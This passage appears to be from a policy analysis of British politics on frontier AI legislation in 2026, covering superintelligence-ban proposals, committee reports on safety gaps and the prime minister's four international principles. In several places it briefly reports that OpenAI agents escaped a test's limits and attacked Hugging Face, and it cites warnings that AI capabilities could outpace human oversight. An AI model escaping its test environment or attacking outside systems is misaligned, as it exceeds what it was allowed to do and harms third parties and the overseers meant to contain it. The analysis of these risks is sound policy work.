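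ControlAI also had an older, milder request. Its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is Labour's 2024 pledge in almost the same words. By July, Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians behind the campaign. If that figure is right, many of them did not sign the September letter. Some may have missed it, but asking a government to keep a promise is also easier than supporting a new criminal offence with a life sentence.

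The statement's named supporters include Viscount Camrose, whose questions in the Lords had stopped short of supporting the promised bill, and Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP and former minister. Their support makes it harder to say that these two Conservatives kept quiet because they agreed with the delay. It also suggests that some Conservatives would sign a statement on a subject their party would not take up officially.

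The government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Burnham could refuse the letter's request for a bill without losing much, because the bill would almost certainly run out of time without his help.

### Davey's pause and his party's motion

Davey's speech to the Liberal Democrat conference on 22 September was to propose a treaty that would "press pause on super-intelligent AI". According to *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026), an International AI Safety Agency, possibly based in Britain, would prevent reckless development. The Liberal Democrats had already suggested to ministers in June 2025 an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the call for a pause was the bigger change.

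Davey said the problem was power, which he called "too concentrated", and added that "we must break it up". He also attacked Burnham's newly announced partnership with Donald Trump, under which Britain and the United States would use AI to protect infrastructure such as airspace and shipping routes. He said it fell far short of "the scale of this threat" and left Britain more dependent on an administration "in the pocket of the tech bros". Alencar called this the strongest criticism of AI by any top British political leader.

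A worldwide pause, however, would need the agreement of the Trump administration, which Davey was insulting. Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to propose a similar ban in the US Senate, but Pinsent Masons thought it was unlikely to get far because Trump supported AI development. Burnham could also deflect Davey's demand more easily than a demand for the promised bill, because Labour could have passed the bill with its own majority, while nobody could blame Burnham alone for the lack of a treaty. At Labour's conference Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and work towards a "new global code", so both leaders were now calling for international action.

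Davey's party, the Liberal Democrats, passed a much milder motion the same week. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, moved by Victoria Collins, asked for more investment in British technology, AI training for adults and data centres that share their waste heat with local homes. It did not mention superintelligence or a pause, or call for a frontier AI bill. It noted that 71% of British businesses found unclear rules a barrier to adopting AI, but did not use the figure to criticise the lack of a law.

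The conference passed an amendment moved by Lord Clement-Jones that made the motion somewhat stronger. The original motion asked ministers to widen AISI's scope to include "ethical considerations", such as responsible use of data and avoiding existing inequalities. The amendment replaced these with frontier systems that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm, harm to national security, or significant harm to individuals or groups. The last category included "unsafe or rights-infringing outcomes".

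The change moved the party's attention from fairness towards frontier risk, but it would have changed AISI's work little. The institute already tested frontier models for dangers to national security. The amendment would mainly have added harm to individuals and groups, which might have covered a chatbot that encouraged suicide or produced sexualised images of real people. It gave AISI no power to demand models for testing and did not ask for the institute to be independent of ministers, although Sarah Olney and other Liberal Democrats had called for stronger rules during the previous year.

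| Proposal | Main demand | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The promised bill | AISI testing of the most powerful models | A legal duty to allow testing |
| Sobel's bill | A ban on superintelligence and some of the work leading to it | Inspections, suspensions and criminal penalties for activities in Britain |
| Davey's speech | A treaty to pause superintelligence, with a global agency | None until governments agreed a treaty |
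| The Liberal Democrat motion | A wider scope for AISI and enforceable international standards | No new duty in British law |

Party procedure may explain part of the difference between Davey's speech and the motion. Parties usually settle the text of conference motions weeks ahead, while a leader can rewrite a speech until the last day. Still, Clement-Jones's amendment shows that members could change the section on AISI, and they did not ask for the law that Labour had promised. Members who agreed with Davey that superintelligence threatened humanity had good reason to want AISI to have at least a right to test the models leading up to it.

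### The other parties

There is no known call for the promised bill from the Conservative, Reform UK or Green conferences. This is fairly weak evidence that none was made, since conference speakers cover dozens of subjects and newspapers report only a few. Alencar's comparison of the party leaders also came before the Conservatives met, so it does not cover any later speech by Kemi Badenoch.

Between the King's Speech in May and 15 September, the Commons motions that TheyWorkForYou lists as opposition day business concerned defence spending, puberty blockers, summer jobs and the early release of prisoners. Sobel's was the only item listed in that period with AI or superintelligence in its title. By autumn, the opposition parties had therefore used none of those debates to ask where the promised bill was, and the most ambitious proposal in the Commons had come from a member of the governing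 party.

### Narayan's claim that Britain had already banned superintelligence

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to this pressure at Labour's conference by claiming that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, which would make a new law redundant. Breese reported that Narayan gave two reasons: Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build superintelligence, and copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model using the transformer, the design behind most chatbots.

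The copyright argument starts from a real restriction. Developers have to copy enormous quantities of text to train these models, and in Britain they generally need the owner's permission to copy protected work for this purpose. Getting permission from millions of owners would be slow and very expensive.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, nevertheless said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law therefore makes frontier training in Britain costly and legally risky, but does not forbid it.

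Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the closest the British courts had come to testing the question. Getty accused Stability AI, which makes an image generator, of copying its photographs to train the model. Getty had to abandon that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. A developer can avoid much of the restriction by training its model in another country.

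Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law because it depends on who owns the training material. A company with the right licences could legally train a model that helped people make biological weapons. Copyright law would also catch harmless models trained on pirated novels. The copyright exception that ministers originally preferred would have removed most of the barrier Narayan was now relying on. Ministers were also encouraging companies to build data centres, which would weaken the other barrier.

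Narayan's argument is stronger against Sobel's bill than against the promised one, because a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would achieve little if nobody could build it there. But ControlAI's draft covers projects if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the country. It could apply to researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters even if their model trained in an American data centre, where neither British copyright law nor a shortage of British electricity would stop them.

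The argument is very weak as an objection to the promised bill. Labour had pledged to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and most of those companies already trained them abroad. AISI wanted to test the models because British people and businesses would use them, wherever they were trained.

Narayan also thought Westminster was too gloomy about AI. On 1 October, in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), he called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Less than two weeks later he sounded more worried. In his Imperial College London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to take the warnings from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously" and to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not announce a frontier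 bill. He said Britain could not protect itself alone because powerful models were openly distributed, and that it would need strong institutions as well as laws.

His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison supports his case for investing in AISI, but it also supports his critics, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI still needed the companies' permission to test their models.

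## September to December 2026: committees ask for legislation and Burnham puts international principles first

On 14 September 2026, six days after Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, the parliamentary committee he chaired called for a much broader AI law. A second committee reported in November that Britain had ten gaps in its AI safety framework, including the lack of any legal right to test a model. On 30 November, Andy Burnham responded to the growing alarm with four principles for an international agreement, and left a British law for later.

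### What the human rights committee wanted

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) dealt mostly with harm AI was already causing. The committee, which has up to six MPs and six peers, concentrated on equal treatment, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places without consent.

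People often do not know that AI played a part in a decision about them, so they have no reason to complain. If they find out, their legal recourse is mostly against the organisation that used the system. The committee thought large developers were far too free to pass liability on to these customers, who are often smaller and less able to find a fault. Conservative ministers had described the same problem in 2024, using their example of a fictional accountancy firm, but the committee wanted a law to fix it.

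That law would sort AI systems by risk. A tool for planning parties would face light rules, while a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every company in the supply chain would have to check high-risk systems for possible harm, and those best able to prevent it would have heavier duties. Organisations would have to say when they used AI to make important decisions about people. The law would also ban some uses, such as guessing people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

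In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a single independent regulator to set codes of practice, take complaints and punish wrongdoing. Liberal Democrats and the Conservative peer Lord Holmes had wanted a similar regulator for years, but other Conservative peers, such as Lord Harper, opposed the idea.

The report said much less about frontier models, and its section on the AI Security Institute (AISI) was about two pages long. But the committee complained that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones, and that AISI had no statutory power. Its most drastic proposal was for the law to prohibit very powerful future systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risked widespread and very serious harm, including by evading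 human control. It is unclear from the wording whether a company could build such a system if it first showed that people could control it. The committee wanted a public consultation on exactly what to ban.

This proposal resembled Sobel's bill, but the committee had started looking at superintelligence before he announced it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records a December 2025 hearing with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that nobody could reliably control a superintelligent machine. Lord Alton, a crossbencher, chaired both that hearing and the September 2026 meeting that agreed the final text.

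Rijo noted that the committee reminded ministers of the bill they had promised in their first King's Speech. But that bill would have met few of the committee's demands. According to UK Parliament, a witness had told the committee in October 2025 that ministers were describing the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that it would probably be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. The committee was using Labour's broken promise to argue for a different and much broader law. Ministers had two months to reply, until mid-November.

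### Why the committees took two years

The human rights committee began its inquiry in July 2025, a year after the King's Speech. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists a hearing as late as 25 February 2026. This is a normal pace for a large inquiry. The committee had set out to study AI and human rights, not why the frontier bill was late.

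When the Business and Trade Committee questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 8 July 2026, its AI inquiry was still about companies and jobs, as the title of its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) indicates. It turned to safety that autumn, after the incidents and resignations that had also drawn attention to Sobel's bill.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its new inquiry on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about this evidence, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed a report within four weeks and published it on 18 November. A committee could therefore have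 examined the missing bill fairly quickly at any time since 2024, although it would have had fewer incidents to cite.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the obvious one to ask for legislation. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, had publicly expressed concern about the bill since March 2025. But when Burnham took office in July 2026, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade absorbed the department the committee scrutinised.

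On 4 September Onwurah, still chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked who had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's AI action plan. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI.

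Liam Byrne's business committee became responsible for scrutinising the new department. Byrne still used its old name, the Business and Trade Committee, in a letter that asked for a reply by 15 September. By 23 September Narayan was addressing it as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. At least six of its eleven members in November had attended the July hearing on business and jobs. Onwurah was not a member, and neither were George Freeman and Kit Malthouse, the Conservatives who had questioned Peter Kyle as members of the science committee in December 2024.

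The merger therefore took the subject away from the MPs who knew most about the broken promise and gave it to a committee that also covered trade and business. Narayan's job also made scrutiny harder because it was split between the merged department and the Cabinet Office, which was outside the remit of Byrne's committee. Yet the business committee produced a detailed report on frontier AI within months of the merger, while the science committee is not known to have published one on the missing bill in two years. Byrne's interest in AI seems to have mattered more than the change in departments.

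### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) was much closer to Labour's original pledge than the human rights report was. It stated that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and that AISI was not a regulator. The table compares the ten gaps the report identified, and the general direction of its remedies, with what ministers had said about the promised bill.

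| What was missing | Direction of the remedy | In the promised bill, as ministers described it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Government decides, and answers to Parliament | No, beyond a decision about which models to cover |
| Legal powers over model access | A statutory right to obtain models | Yes |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Someone other than the developer verifies them | Partly, through AISI's tests |
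| Controls on training and internal use | Enforceable rules on containing models | No sign of them |
| Proof of safety before release | Developers supply evidence first | Partly, through AISI's tests |
| Compulsory incident reporting | A legal duty to report | No sign of one |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A legal "power to stop" | No sign of one |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger protection before a model becomes impossible to recall | No sign of them |
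| Liability and redress | Better ways to hold companies responsible | No sign of them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Stronger protection for staff who raise concerns | No sign of it |

The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a new model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a developer disagreed about safety. The promised bill would have fully addressed only one of these gaps, though an important one.

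A right of access would solve the first of these problems but not the last. Suppose AISI found that a model could break into hospital networks, but the developer thought its safeguards were good enough. Under the promised bill, as far as ministers had described it, the developer would have had to allow the test but could still have released the model. AISI could have warned ministers or the public, but no one could have overruled the company without a power to halt deployment.

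Incident reporting raises a different problem, because the company that causes an incident may not be its victim. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then close to becoming law, would make essential services, data centres and managed IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report a serious attack on its systems, but the rule would not by itself oblige an AI developer to report that its agent had escaped from a test and attacked somebody else's website. Later regulations would determine whether the government's October amendment filled this gap.

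The Hugging Face attack also shows why the committee wanted controls on unreleased models. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, so a law that applied only once a product went on sale would have applied too late.

A power to stop deployment would have limits, because most of the leading developers were based in the United States or China, as the committee acknowledged. Chinese developers were releasing a growing number of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ministers could do very little about such a model once copies had spread, so the only useful safeguards were those applied before release, and a British law could not reliably impose them on a company in China.

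Partly for this reason, the committee thought no single approach would be enough. It wanted targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would work somewhat like workplace safety law, which makes employers responsible for finding and reducing dangers without listing every one. A general duty could outlast changes in technology better than a detailed rule, but a developer might not know whether it had done enough until after something had gone wrong.

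The committee also argued that safety rules would help the economy. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and said the country would miss these gains if people and businesses did not trust the technology. Narayan had made a similar point to the human rights committee early in 2026, saying that Britain would benefit only if people adopted AI "with trust", according to UK Parliament. The committee's argument directly answered the Conservative claim that regulation drives investment away, but trust is hard to measure, and its figures are for the possible benefits of AI, not of regulating it.

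### Whether Conservative members agreed

Byrne's committee had seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. If the Conservatives, John Cooper and Alison Griffiths, had supported the report, they would have been asking for legal powers over AI companies four months after their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned against overregulation.

Their membership alone does not prove this, because Labour had enough members to pass the report against all the others. Select committees usually try to agree their reports without a vote, but any member can force one, and the formal minutes then list who voted each way. The report's summary mentions no disagreement, but summaries normally wouldn't. A Conservative who let the text pass without a vote might also have disliked parts of it.

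The human rights committee had six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher. According to Rijo, ten of the twelve attended the meeting that agreed the committee's report, so at least one Conservative must have been there. Rijo's detailed account mentions no vote. If there was none, at least one Conservative accepted a report calling for a single regulator and a ban on some forms of superintelligence without forcing a vote. Committee members speak for themselves, so this would not amount to a change in party policy.

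### Burnham's four principles

Burnham gave his response on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up their work. It did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It concluded, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

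He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent victim was the Department for Work and Pensions. The investigation was not finished, but the speed and nature of that attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

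Burnham proposed four principles:

- People should keep control of AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

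Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed many of his committee's own. The second matches the committee's call for incident reporting, and the third matches its call for independent verification. But the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham's office was asking companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offering them AISI's help, with no penalty for companies that declined.

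Byrne then asked whether the laboratories would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, replied that the companies themselves were saying intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried". Their worry might make them more willing to accept rules, but it does not guarantee they will follow voluntary ones when a competitor is about to overtake them.

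Burnham also called AISI "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with founding it. This made it harder for Conservatives to attack a policy that still relied on Sunak's institute and voluntary testing.

### An international agreement before a British law

Burnham wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier models and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

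The official statement promised to pass one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and did not mention a frontier AI bill. Burnham indicated that a dedicated British law would come later. Ministers had not ruled out legislation in September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that they were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But within a week of Burnham's evidence, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing before release.

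There is a good argument for starting with an international agreement. British law cannot stop a laboratory in California from letting an AI system design its successor, and companies would find it much harder to avoid rules that every large market shared. An agreement would also reduce the risk of developers punishing Britain by withholding new models from customers there.

But an agreement among twenty governments could take years or fail. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could lead on global guardrails but needed both the United States and China to join. If either refused, a government waiting for agreement would have a reason to keep waiting. Countries that sign a compact also need a way to make companies obey it. Burnham's principle that developers should report incidents quickly would probably need a British law, unless ministers were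 content to rely on voluntary reports again.

Ministers could have pursued domestic legislation and international principles at the same time. A duty to let AISI test models sold in Britain did not need anyone else's consent, and a working law might have given British negotiators something to show other governments. Byrne's committee took roughly this view. It recommended domestic measures for the short and medium term and, on the same day, invited evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during its presidency.

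Breese reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. The international route may also have suited them for this reason, since four broad principles would be easier to support than a bill, which would have to settle both questions.

### Where the parties stood in early December

Burnham had just said that humans might lose control of AI, and his party had promised a law on the most powerful models two years earlier. The obvious reply for the opposition parties was to ask where that law was. No opposition leader is known to have done so in the first days of December, although a week is a short time to change a policy. The table gives each party's latest known position, which in most cases dates from before Burnham's evidence.

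| Party | Latest known position | Did its leadership demand the promised bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | International principles first, with Reynolds opposed to compulsory testing before release | No, it was postponing the bill |
| Conservatives | Badenoch warned against overregulation in July | No known demand |
| Liberal Democrats | Ed Davey called in September for a treaty to pause superintelligence, while the conference asked for a wider role for AISI | Its spokespeople had asked for an AI bill, but Davey's main demand was international |
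| Scottish National Party | Some of its politicians signed the September letter supporting Sobel's ban | No known demand |
| Plaid Cymru | Ben Lake wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and led a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI in November | No known demand |
| Reform UK | No known position on frontier legislation | No known demand |
| Greens | A cautious approach to AI in their 2024 manifesto, with no known later demand for a frontier law | No known demand |

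Davey was best placed to criticise Burnham, but he too was mainly asking for an international agreement. He wanted that agreement to pause development, while Burnham's four principles would let it continue if people kept control.

One of the Conservatives' 2024 conditions for legislating was that voluntary measures looked unreliable. A committee with two Conservative members had now reported that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, and AISI had warned that AI might outpace human oversight. Badenoch could have argued that these findings met her party's condition and asked Burnham why he was waiting, but this would have been hard to reconcile with her remarks in July.
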